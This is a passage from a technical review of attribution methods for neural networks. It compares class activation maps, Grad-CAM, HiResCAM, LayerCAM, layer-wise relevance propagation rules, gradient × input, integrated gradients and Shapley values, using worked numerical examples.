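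The αβ rule also appears in two notations. Montavon and colleagues subtract the β term and require α − β = 1, while Koenen and Wright add it and require α + β = 1. The common setting is therefore α = 2, with β = 1 in the first notation and β = −1 in the second. Nyiri and Gibaru, who also add the term, included a version with both values at 0.5. This version gives positive scores to inputs that lowered a unit's activation, although the negative term is meant to give them negative scores. A rule's formula identifies it more reliably than its name does. The positive-only rule has only positive weights or contributions in its denominator, while the basic rule has the full signed sum.

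## How class activation maps work and which networks allow them

A class activation map scores each location in the feature maps of a convolutional layer, usually the last one, whereas relevance propagation carries shares of the output back to the inputs. Software then enlarges the coarse grid of scores to the size of the image and overlays it as a heatmap. In some small convolutional networks the scores are exact shares of the logit, but in others they can be badly wrong, depending mainly on what follows the last convolution.

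### Maps that add up to the logit

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer. Global average pooling replaces each feature map with a single number, its average. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of map $k$ at location $(i,j)$, $Z$ the number of locations, and $w_k^c$ the weight of map $k$ for class $c$. The logit is then

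$$y^c=\sum_k w_k^c\left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}\right)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}M^c_{ij},\qquad M^c_{ij}=\sum_k w_k^cA^k_{ij}$$

The two expressions differ only in the order of the sums. The network averages each map and then weights the averages, while CAM weights the maps first and then adds them up at each location to get the class activation map $M^c$. The values of $M^c$, divided by $Z$, add up to the logit. Zhou and colleagues set the output bias to zero, which they say has little or no effect on accuracy. If a network keeps its bias, the map does not assign that part of the logit to any location.

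Take a network whose last layer produces two 2 × 2 maps:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The class weights are +1 and −1 and the averages are 1 and 0.5, so the logit is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The class activation map has 4 at top left and −2 at bottom right. Dividing these values by 4, the number of positions, gives shares of +1 and −0.5, which add up to the logit.

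The basic rule of relevance propagation gives the same shares if it stops at this layer and adds up the two maps. The positive-only rule would give the whole 0.5 to the top left and nothing to the bottom right.

### Grad-CAM and the evidence against a class

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to networks with other endings by taking the weights from derivatives:

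$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\right)$$

In the example, raising any cell of the first map by 1 raises the logit by 0.25, and raising any cell of the second map by 1 lowers it by 0.25. The averaged derivatives are therefore 0.25 and −0.25, and the weighted sum of the maps has +1 at top left and −0.5 at bottom right. This is the class activation map divided by 4. Selvaraju and colleagues prove that the two methods produce the same map, up to scale, whenever a network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. Rescaling the heatmap to run from 0 to 1 removes the difference in scale, but it also makes weak evidence look as strong as strong evidence.

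Grad-CAM falls between the two families of methods because it takes its weights from derivatives, as in sensitivity analysis, and applies them to activations, as in decomposition. With global average pooling, the result is a true decomposition until the final ReLU changes the bottom right's score from −0.5 to 0. The remaining score of 1 is twice the logit, and the heatmap doesn't show that the bottom right lowered the logit.

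Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because negative locations in a photograph probably belong to other objects. When they drew boxes around objects using the heatmaps, leaving out the ReLU raised the error from 59.65% to 74.98%. But finding an object is a different task from explaining a logit. Taking the absolute value of every derivative lowered the error in the same test to 58.19%, even though it counts evidence against a class as evidence for it.

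For a small network that separates two classes or predicts a quantity, the negative locations matter as much as the positive ones. The simplest way to keep them is to leave out the ReLU. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, also regards the map before the ReLU as the original explanation. Alternatively, Selvaraju and colleagues propose reversing the sign of the derivatives to draw a second map of the counter-evidence.

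Explaining a probability instead of a logit changes the map again. Cai proves that, before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map for the probability $p^c$ is a weighted sum of differences between the logit maps $E$ of the classes:

$$E^c_{\text{prob}}=p^c\sum_{k\neq c}p^k\left(E^c-E^k\right)$$

Suppose the example has a second class with weights +1 and 0. Its map has +1 at top left and zero elsewhere. Subtracting it from the first class's map removes the top left and leaves −0.5 at bottom right. The top left supports both classes equally, so it doesn't help distinguish them. However, the probability map fades when the network is very confident, because the other classes' probabilities are close to zero. In one of Cai's examples, a network was so certain that a photo showed an axolotl (a salamander) that the probability map failed to highlight the animal, although the logit map still did.

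### Networks that flatten their maps

Many small convolutional networks flatten the final maps into one list of numbers and pass it to one or more dense layers, instead of using global average pooling. Each location then has its own weight, and averaging the derivatives mixes these weights.

Suppose the last convolutional layer has one map with two cells, whose activations are 3 and 1, and a single dense layer gives them weights of +1 and −1. The logit is 3 − 1 = 2. Its derivatives with respect to the two activations are +1 and −1, which average to 0, so the Grad-CAM heatmap is blank.

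Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose multiplying each derivative by the activation at the same location, without averaging:

$$H^c=\sum_k\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication cell by cell. HiResCAM assigns the values 3 and −1 to the two cells, and these values add up to the logit. At the input layer, the same formula would be gradient × input.

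Other weights lead to different errors in Grad-CAM. In this table the activations are always 3 and 1, and the HiResCAM scores are those before any final ReLU:

| Weights | Logit | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 4 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| +1, −1 | 2 | (3, −1) | (0, 0) |
| +2, −1 | 5 | (6, −1) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| +1, 0 | 3 | (3, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| +1, −2 | 1 | (3, −2) | (0, 0) |

With weights of +2 and −1, Grad-CAM gives a positive score to a cell that lowered the logit. With weights of +1 and 0, it gives a positive score to a cell that the network ignores. Its scores are correct here only when the weights are equal, which global average pooling guarantees.

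Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact when one dense layer follows the last convolutional layer. The logit is then a weighted sum of activations plus a bias. Each derivative is a weight, so HiResCAM's products of derivative and activation are the terms of that sum. Setting the activations at a location to zero lowers the logit by exactly that location's score. If a pooling layer comes before the dense layer, as it often does in small networks, the user can apply HiResCAM to the pooled maps. The same argument holds, but the heatmap is coarser.

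The proof does not extend to networks with two or more dense layers. Suppose two dense layers compute the larger of the two activations, as the max network in the previous section did. HiResCAM gives (3, 0), which adds up to the output of 3. But setting the first cell to zero would lower the output only to 1, because the second cell's activation of 1 would then be the larger. A location with no connection to the output still scores zero, since its derivatives are zero. For sensitive applications, Draelos and Carin recommend CAM with global average pooling or HiResCAM with a single dense layer.

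Cai derives HiResCAM from Shapley values, treating each location in the map as a player in a game whose payoff is the output. If a linear approximation replaces the layers above the map, each location's Shapley value equals its HiResCAM score. The approximation is exact if those layers are a single dense layer. Cai's own method, ShapleyCAM, adds second derivatives. For the logit of a ReLU network, these are zero except where a unit switches on or off, so ShapleyCAM offers nothing new for explaining that logit.

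### How often Grad-CAM highlights the wrong places

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, studied a small network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the feature maps to zero, so the lower half of the image, apart from a strip near the boundary, could not affect the output. All the other weights were random. They proved that with more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score is positive wherever the image is not black, including in the disconnected part.

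The ReLU contributes to this result. With random weights, the scores before the ReLU are as likely to be negative as positive, so they average to zero. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which leaves a positive average. The scores in the disconnected half are wrong with or without the ReLU, but a user who saw both signs might be more likely to recognise them as noise.

The theorem covers only untrained networks, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues also trained a much deeper one, similar to the image classifier VGG-16. Its dense layers had no connection to the lower part of the last maps, yet the correct class was among its five highest-ranked answers 87.0% of the time. Grad-CAM still highlighted parts of the image that could not affect the prediction. Most of the related methods they examined also use one weight per map and share the problem, but HiResCAM does not. The study did not include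 a trained small network, but the table row with weights of +1 and 0 shows that the error can occur without random weights or a deep network.

Draelos and Carin measured the gap on photographs, using two deep networks modified to end in a single dense layer. The distance between the Grad-CAM map and the true contributions averaged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the class and the network. For HiResCAM it was always 0, as the proof guarantees. Crowd workers compared the two kinds of map for 250 image-class pairs. For most classes they judged the Grad-CAM maps larger, smoother and more focused on the named object, so a user who picked the better-looking heatmap would often have picked the less accurate one.

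*LayerCAM* offers another way to avoid averaging. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, wanted finer heatmaps for locating objects, and their method produces maps at several layers that they then combine. Like HiResCAM, it multiplies derivatives and activations location by location, but it first sets negative derivatives to zero:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\right)\odot A^k\right)$$

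For activations of 3 and 1 and weights of +1 and −1, LayerCAM gives (3, 0). If two maps overlap at a location and contribute +2 and −3, the location lowers the logit by 1, but LayerCAM scores it +2. Cai objects that LayerCAM and similar methods are based on a confusion between finding objects and explaining decisions, and argues that any ReLU should be applied after the contributions are summed. For a small network with one dense layer, LayerCAM discards information that HiResCAM keeps.

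### Fine maps made from small patches

Each cell in a feature map depends on a limited patch of the image, called its receptive field. After one 3 × 3 convolution, the patch is 3 × 3 pixels. A second 3 × 3 convolution combines nine neighbouring cells, whose patches overlap, so each new cell depends on 5 × 5 pixels. A 2 × 2 pooling layer between the two convolutions enlarges the patch to 8 × 8.

Small networks tend to have fine maps in which each cell depends on only a small area of the image. For example, two unpadded 3 × 3 convolutions turn a 28 × 28 image of a digit into 24 × 24 maps. VGG-16 reduces a 224 × 224 photograph to 14 × 14 maps, and each of those cells depends on a large area. In the masked network of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the dense layers ignored the bottom nine of the 14 rows. These nine rows correspond to 144 rows of pixels, but only the lowest 54 had no influence on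 the output, because the cells higher up also depended on the other 90.

A small network's heatmap is easier to trace back to the image. With two 3 × 3 convolutions, each cell depends only on the 5 × 5 patch of pixels around its centre. In a handwritten digit, a patch that size may contain an edge or the end of a stroke, but rarely a whole loop. The map can therefore show which strokes raised the logit for "8", but it cannot score the closed loop as a unit when the loop is larger than the patch.

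This also makes global average pooling less suitable for a small network, because averaging discards the position of each pattern. A network with 5 × 5 patches could hardly distinguish a short bar at the top of an image from the same bar at the bottom. A deeper network can encode the arrangement of patterns in its later convolutional layers before it averages.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much accuracy three larger networks lost when global average pooling replaced their dense layers. The top-1 error, the share of images for which the highest-ranked class was wrong, rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet and from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet. For AlexNet, the shallowest of the three, it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, then fell to 44.9% when two convolutional layers were added. This recovery suggests that depth matters, though AlexNet also lost large dense layers, which may explain part of the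 increase. For a small network, keeping one dense layer and using HiResCAM gives an exact map without this loss of accuracy.

Purely dense networks have no class activation maps, even when their input is an image. For example, the climate network of Mamalakis and colleagues takes a world map as input, but its hidden units don't correspond to places on the globe. A user can multiply those units' activations by their derivatives, but must carry the scores back to the inputs to learn anything about location. HiResCAM works with any number of spatial dimensions, so for a one-dimensional convolutional network that takes sensor signals, it gives a score for each stretch of time.

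### Which layer to use

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM can use any convolutional layer, but a layer with finer maps helps only if its units already respond to something specific to the class. When Zhou and colleagues cut GoogLeNet short so that its last maps were 14 × 14 instead of 7 × 7, its top-5 localization error fell from 49.34% to 43.00%, even though it classified images less accurately. However, Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM heatmaps got steadily worse at earlier layers, where the maps are finer. They attribute this to the smaller receptive fields of those layers, which respond only to local features.

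Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) also point out in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* that a heatmap from the last convolutional layer explains only the layers above it and treats everything below as preprocessing. This is a much easier task than explaining the whole network, so they compared methods at the same layer. They joined four photographs into a grid and measured how much of the positive score fell on the photograph of the right class.

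Across seven deep networks, Grad-CAM did poorly except near the final layer, while one version of relevance propagation scored well throughout. At the final layer, gradient × input, with the activations as the input, did about as well as Grad-CAM, partly because the two calculations coincide in networks that end in global average pooling.

Rao and colleagues also built a version of the test in which each photograph had its own output layer. Two of the four photographs showed the same class, but only one of them could affect the output. Grad-CAM highlighted both, because it averages the derivatives over the whole grid and so gives each map a single weight. LayerCAM did not have this problem.

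Despite these results, Grad-CAM may still work in small networks, even though all their layers are early ones. An early layer in a deep network has simple features, but it also has many layers above it, which can make the derivatives vary greatly from place to place. *Relevance-CAM* (2021) attributes noisy heatmaps at intermediate layers to these erratic derivatives, and takes the map weights from relevance propagation instead. The last convolutional layer of a small network also has simple features, but it may have only one or two layers above it. This layer is normally the best choice, because using an earlier one makes the patches even smaller and loses the guarantee for HiResCAM.

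### Whether a heatmap survives retraining

Users sometimes take a stable heatmap as a sign that a network relies on the same evidence as before. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that such a claim makes sense only for a named attribution method. They trained three large networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and compared each network's heatmaps before and after fine-tuning, the stage that adjusts the earlier layers as well. To separate changes in the heatmaps from corrected mistakes, they used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. The scores measure how much the highlighted areas overlapped, with 1 meaning complete overlap:

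| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that uses higher-order derivatives to weight the maps. InceptionV3 looks the most stable with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 looks the most stable with Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 looks the least stable with both. The study covers only two related methods and no small networks. It also measures consistency rather than correctness, and a heatmap should change if fine-tuning changes what the network relies on.

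The two-cell example shows how the same effect can arise in a small network. Suppose retraining changes the weights from +1 and −1 to +1.2 and −1. The LayerCAM scores go from (3, 0) to (3.6, 0), and after rescaling the heatmap looks the same. The Grad-CAM scores go from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0.1), so a blank heatmap now shows a bright first cell and a dimmer second one. A reader comparing the Grad-CAM heatmaps could conclude that the explanation is completely new, although the network has barely changed. With global average pooling, both cells would share one weight, and raising it from 1 to 1.2 would leave the rescaled heatmaps from both methods unchanged.

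## What has been proved about when the methods agree

HiResCAM multiplies derivatives by activations. In a ReLU network, the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) computes the same products in a different way. Several groups have proved this, and their proofs also show which activation functions make the two methods disagree. In a ReLU network, LRP can differ from gradient × input only when it uses its other sharing rules, and those rules can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

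### The basic rule as a modified derivative

To compute the derivative of a network's output with respect to one of its inputs, the chain rule multiplies the weights and the slopes of the activation functions along each path from that input to the output, then adds up the products. Ancona and colleagues proved that the basic LRP rule performs the same calculation, except that it replaces the slope $f'(z)$ of each activation function with the ratio $f(z)/z$, the unit's output divided by its input. Multiplying the result by the value of the network input gives the LRP score.

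The proof works backward from the logit. Let $D_j$ be the modified derivative of the logit with respect to unit $j$, and suppose that the unit's relevance is $R_j=a_jD_j$. This is true of the logit itself, whose relevance is its own value and whose derivative with respect to itself is 1. Since $a_j=f(z_j)$, the basic rule gives each unit $i$ in the layer below

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{z_j}\,a_jD_j=a_i\sum_jw_{ij}\,\frac{f(z_j)}{z_j}\,D_j=a_iD_i$$

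The last step is the chain rule with the ratio in place of the slope. Repeating the argument down to the inputs gives $R_i=x_iD_i$.

For a ReLU unit, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when the unit is on and both 0 when it is off. The basic rule is therefore identical to gradient × input in a ReLU network of any depth, provided the bias stays in the denominator and the stabilizer is negligible. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) and *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) had already proved this case. Both proofs also cover max pooling if the largest value receives all the relevance. Under these conditions, a user who wants the basic rule can compute gradient × input without LRP software.

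Shrikumar and colleagues state the result for all piecewise linear activation functions, which is slightly too broad. It holds for the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small constant, but not for a function that rises with a slope of 1 and levels off at 1. At a sum of 2, that function's ratio of output to sum is 0.5, while its slope is 0.

### Sigmoid, softplus and tanh units

Many older small networks use smooth activation functions. The sigmoid rises from 0 to 1, tanh rises from −1 to 1, and softplus is a rounded version of ReLU. For these functions, the ratio and the slope differ:

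| Activation function | Value at $z=0$ | Ratio and slope at $z=2$ | At $z=0.01$ | At $z=-0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Tanh | 0 | 0.48 and 0.07 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.44 and 0.10 | 50.2 and 0.25 | −49.8 and 0.25 |
| Softplus | 0.69 | 1.06 and 0.88 | 69.8 and 0.50 | −68.8 and 0.50 |

Sigmoid and softplus units have a positive output when their sum is zero, so the ratio of output to sum is very large near that point and changes sign with the sum. Suppose a sigmoid unit receives inputs of 2.01 and 2.00 with weights of 1 and −1, giving a sum of 0.01, and passes its value of about 0.5025 directly to the output. The basic rule gives the inputs scores of about 101 and −100.5, while gradient × input gives 0.50 and −0.50. A stabilizer limits the size of the basic rule's scores, but the stabilizer's own size then largely determines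 them.

For sigmoid units there is an exact repair, because a sigmoid is a shifted and rescaled tanh:

$$\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh(z/2)$$

A user can replace each hidden sigmoid unit with a tanh unit without changing the function the network computes. To do this, the user halves the unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, and adds half of each original outgoing weight to the bias of the unit it leads to. In the example, the basic rule then gives 0.50 and −0.50, and the remaining 0.50 goes to the new bias.

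DeepLIFT avoids the problem in another way. Ancona and colleagues proved that its standard version also follows the chain rule, with a ratio of differences from the baseline:

$$\frac{f(z)-f(\hat z)}{z-\hat z}$$

Here $\hat z$ is the unit's sum when the network receives the baseline input. This ratio is the average slope between the two sums, so for a sigmoid it never exceeds 0.25. If only the output unit is a sigmoid, as in many two-class networks, it is enough to explain the logit instead of the probability, as Shrikumar and colleagues did.

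With tanh units, LRP's basic rule can improve on gradient × input. For example, a network that computes tanh(*x*) outputs 0.96 at *x* = 2, where the curve is nearly flat. Gradient × input gives the input a score of only 0.14, while the basic rule gives it the full 0.96. The claim that the basic rule adds nothing to gradient × input therefore holds only for ReLU and its close relatives.

### What the biases take

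Kindermans and colleagues treat each bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. In a ReLU network the scores then add up exactly:

$$f(x)=\sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}+\sum_j b_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}$$

For the pump, the second sum is the earlier difference of −2 between the contributions and the logit. The difference between the input scores and the output can be much larger, and a user can measure it for any prediction by subtracting the sum of the scores from the logit.

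In some cases the biases account for the whole output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, like a predicted risk that stops rising above some dose. At *x* = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient × input gives the only input a score of 0, although setting *x* to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

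Sundararajan and colleagues believed that LRP avoids this failure. The equivalence proof shows that the basic rule does not, since it must also give 0. The αβ, γ and positive-only rules give 0 as well, because the hidden unit is off and contributes nothing to the output. Their own method, integrated gradients, averages the derivative along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-\hat x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\hat x+t(x-\hat x)\bigr)\,dt$$

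From a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole output.

Shrikumar and colleagues reported a possible effect of biases in a network with one convolutional and three dense layers, including the output layer. The network's task was to detect whether a DNA sequence contained both of two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. For the sequence they displayed, gradient × input missed GATA, while an early version of DeepLIFT found both patterns. They attribute DeepLIFT's advantage to non-zero biases. The hidden units were a kind of leaky ReLU, so the basic rule would have matched gradient × input and missed GATA too. One sequence is weak evidence, but the network was small and the right answer was known.

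These methods largely agree in networks without biases. Ancona and colleagues proved that the basic rule then matches DeepLIFT with an all-zeros baseline, provided the activation function is zero at zero. In a ReLU network, integrated gradients from zero also match, because the same units stay active along the line from zero to the input, so the derivative is constant. A user who trains a small ReLU network without biases can therefore get the results of all four methods by computing gradient × input.

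### Linear models

On a linear model with an all-zeros baseline, gradient × input, the basic rule, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all give each input its weight times its value. So does occlusion, which replaces one input at a time with zero and records the change in the output. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) extends the connection to Shapley values. The positive-only rule is an exception. For $x_1-x_2$ at (3, 1), it gives (2, 0), while the other methods give (3, −1).

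Ancona and colleagues also proved a converse. For the methods they compared, the scores of a group of inputs add up to the change in the output from removing that group, for groups of every size, only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. For example, suppose a model outputs the larger of its two inputs. At (3, 1), removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 2, removing $x_2$ lowers it by 0, and removing both lowers it by 3. No two scores can match all three changes, so any pair of scores leaves out part of how the inputs interact.

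Even when the methods agree completely, their scores may not be informative about the data. Kindermans and colleagues point out that a model's weights must cancel noise as well as pick up the signal. Suppose one sensor records a signal of 1 plus interference of 10, and a second records only the interference. A model that subtracts the second reading from the first recovers the signal perfectly. The scores are 11 and −10, although the second sensor contains no information about the signal by itself. The scores describe the model's arithmetic correctly, but a scientist would be wrong to read them as showing where the signal occurs.

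Kindermans and colleagues saw a related effect in a network with 200 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. The basic rule's heatmaps were crisp on clean images, partly because black pixels had a value of zero and therefore always got a score of zero. As they added noise to the pixels, the heatmaps deteriorated, while the plain derivatives stayed fairly stable.

### One function, three networks

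Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, classify the basic rule as a gradient-based method because of the equivalence. Anything that LRP adds in a ReLU network must come from its other rules, and these depend on how the network arranges its calculation. The max network described earlier has three hidden units, but two are enough for non-negative inputs:

$$\max(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

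At (3, 1) the hidden units have the values 2 and 1. Raising $x_1$ raises the output by the same amount, and raising $x_2$ lowers one unit and raises the other equally, so gradient × input is again (3, 0). The positive-only rule gives the first unit's relevance of 2 to $x_1$ and the second unit's relevance of 1 to $x_2$. The scores are (2, 1), compared with (2.5, 0.5) in the three-unit network. Swapping the roles of $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the formula gives yet another network for the same function, with yet another set of scores:

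| Rule, at (3, 1) | Three hidden units | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, basic rule | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| γ rule, γ = 1 | (2.7, 0.3) | (2.4, 0.6) | (3, 0) |
| Positive-only rule | (2.5, 0.5) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) |
| αβ rule, α = 2, β = 1 | (3.5, −0.5) | (4, −1) | (3, 0) |
| $w^2$ rule in the first layer | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 2) | (3, 0) |

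The αβ rule uses α = 1 and β = 0 for units with only positive contributions. Every pair in the table adds up to 3, so a user cannot choose among them by checking conservation. Sarpong and Commey point out more generally that LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients differ in how they distribute a total.

In the two-unit networks, the positive-only rule also gives equal inputs unequal attributions. At (2, 2), it gives (0, 2) in one network and (2, 0) in the other, although the function is symmetric in its inputs.

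Sundararajan and colleagues regard such differences as a defect because they violate implementation invariance, which requires the same scores for networks that compute the same function. They argue that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the inputs, a task defined without reference to the network's internal design. Training can also reach different weights for the same function depending on the initialization, and they consider it undesirable for the explanation to change with the weights.

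Their proof that LRP violates the requirement needs a qualification. It uses two small networks:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

At (3, 1) both networks output 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues report LRP scores of (1.5, −0.5) for one and (2, −1) for the other. These scores match the basic rule with the bias left out of the denominator. With the bias included, both networks get (3, −1). *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the finding about LRP without distinguishing between these two versions of the rule. In ReLU networks, the basic rule with biases included is invariant because the gradient is. The max networks have no biases, so the differences in the table come entirely from the sharing rules.

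The positive-only rule can even give most of the credit to an input with no effect. Take a network whose output is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x_2)$$

The last two terms always cancel. At (3, 1) the output is 3, but the positive-only rule counts the contributions of 3 and 1,000 and ignores the −1,000, so it gives about 0.01 to $x_1$ and 2.99 to $x_2$. Rao and colleagues did something similar with VGG19, a deep image classifier. They added a layer in which the contributions of disconnected image regions cancelled out. The predictions stayed the same, but nearly all the positive-only scores moved to regions that could not affect the output. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an extreme case, but partial cancellation between hidden units is common, and the rule ignores the negative contributions there too.

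Some differences between implementations are easy to remove. Batch normalization, a layer that rescales and shifts each unit by amounts that are fixed after training, can affect LRP scores. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to merge this layer with the convolution before it. This leaves the function unchanged and lets everyone apply LRP to the same version of the network. It would not help with the max networks, which have nothing to merge.

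### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, depends only on the function. Let $v(S)$ be the output when the inputs in the set $S$ have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. For $n$ inputs, the score of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. The earlier result of (2.5, 0.5) for the max function at (3, 1) therefore holds for all three networks, but the positive-only rule matches it only in the three-unit network.

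The Shapley value is the only way of computing scores from the values of $v$ that has these four properties. The scores add up to the change from the baseline, an input that never affects $v$ gets zero, interchangeable inputs get equal scores, and the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their scores. Sixt and Landgraf note that no comparable set of axioms singles out deep Taylor decomposition.

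More than one method satisfies implementation invariance. Integrated gradients also depend only on the function, and at (3, 1) they give (3, 0) because the slope with respect to $x_2$ is zero all along the line from the origin. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the corresponding case for the minimum of 1 and 3, where integrated gradients give the entire output to the input with the value 1 and the Shapley value gives each input half. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective." The two methods differ because the Shapley value changes one input at a time, while integrated gradients change all of them together.

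One practical objection to the Shapley value, that there are too many combinations of inputs to evaluate, is weaker for small tables. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has far too many combinations, but a table with 10 columns has only 1,024, which a small network can process almost instantly. A table with 20 columns has about a million. The other objection, that many combinations mix actual and baseline values in ways that do not occur in the training data, applies to tables of any size.

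### Whether the internal calculation should count

Defenders of relevance propagation can reject the requirement that networks that compute the same function get the same scores. Montavon and colleagues designed deep Taylor decomposition to exploit the way a trained network breaks its function into simpler ones. On this view, the scores (2, 1) correctly describe how the two-unit max network calculates its output. It starts with $x_2$, which contributes 1, and adds the amount by which $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$, which is 2. The three-unit network calculates the maximum differently, so its scores should differ.

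Sixt and Landgraf call the arguments for this layer-by-layer approach "vague." The approach is reasonable for an engineer who wants to know how a particular network reaches its output. It is less convincing for a doctor who wants to know which measurement accounts for a patient's predicted risk, because two networks that always predict the same risk could get different attributions. It also cannot justify giving 2.99 out of 3 to an input whose effects always cancel, because the positive-only rule reports only half of that internal calculation.

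Users of small networks can check how much this matters by training the network several times from different random weights. The trained networks will rarely compute exactly the same function, so the gradient × input scores are a useful comparison. If those scores and the predictions barely change between runs but the positive-only scores change noticeably, the arrangement of the hidden units is the likely cause.

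### Relevance as a backward game

Ancona and colleagues' framework does not cover the αβ family. *Playing the Network Backward* (May 2026) derives both derivatives and αβ scores from two-player games on the network. It builds on a 2025 proof by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos that the output of a ReLU network equals the value of such a game.

Play starts at the output and moves down one layer at a time. In the game for derivatives, the player whose turn it is stops at units that are off and continues at units that are on. Play then moves to a random unit in the layer below, with probability proportional to the size of the connecting weight, and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. Each path has a multiplier, found by multiplying together the total size of the incoming weights at each unit it passes through, which undoes the division that turned weights into probabilities. The derivative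 for an input is the sum of probability times multiplier over the paths that reach it on the first player's turn, minus the same sum over the paths that reach it on the opponent's turn.

In the two-unit max network at (3, 1), one path reaches $x_1$ with a weight of 1 on the first player's turn. Two paths reach $x_2$, each with a weight of 1, one on each player's turn. The derivative is therefore 1 with respect to $x_1$ and 1 − 1 = 0 with respect to $x_2$.

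In the game for the αβ family, the players choose the next unit themselves and receive a bonus for keeping their choices random. At the standard bonus size, their best strategy is to pick each unit with probability proportional to its contribution. α and β weight the positive and negative branches, and the stabilizer becomes an option to leave the game early. The positive-only rule is the simplest case, a random walk along positive contributions. In the two-unit network, the walk ends at $x_1$ with probability 2/3 and at $x_2$ with probability 1/3. Multiplying these by the network's output of 3 gives the attributions (2, 1). In the three-unit network, the probabilities are 5/6 and 1/6, so the attributions are (2.5, 0.5).

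These theorems give a mathematical model for the whole αβ family, whereas deep Taylor decomposition gave one only for the positive-only rule. But they do not show that any member of the family gives correct scores. The user still chooses α and β, and derivatives and αβ scores come from different games. The paper calls its results "representation theorems, not mechanistic inevitabilities" because a network's architecture does not determine which game to play. The games follow the network's own connections, so rebuilding the network changes the paths, and the disagreement between (2, 1) and (2.5, 0.5) remains.

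The framework also suggests new rules. On a large image transformer, making the routes less random and adjusting the attention layers put 0.711 of the score on the labelled object, compared with 0.644 for the best existing methods. Existing LRP rules did better on a test that removes high-scoring pixels and measures the effect on the output. The experiments did not include small networks.

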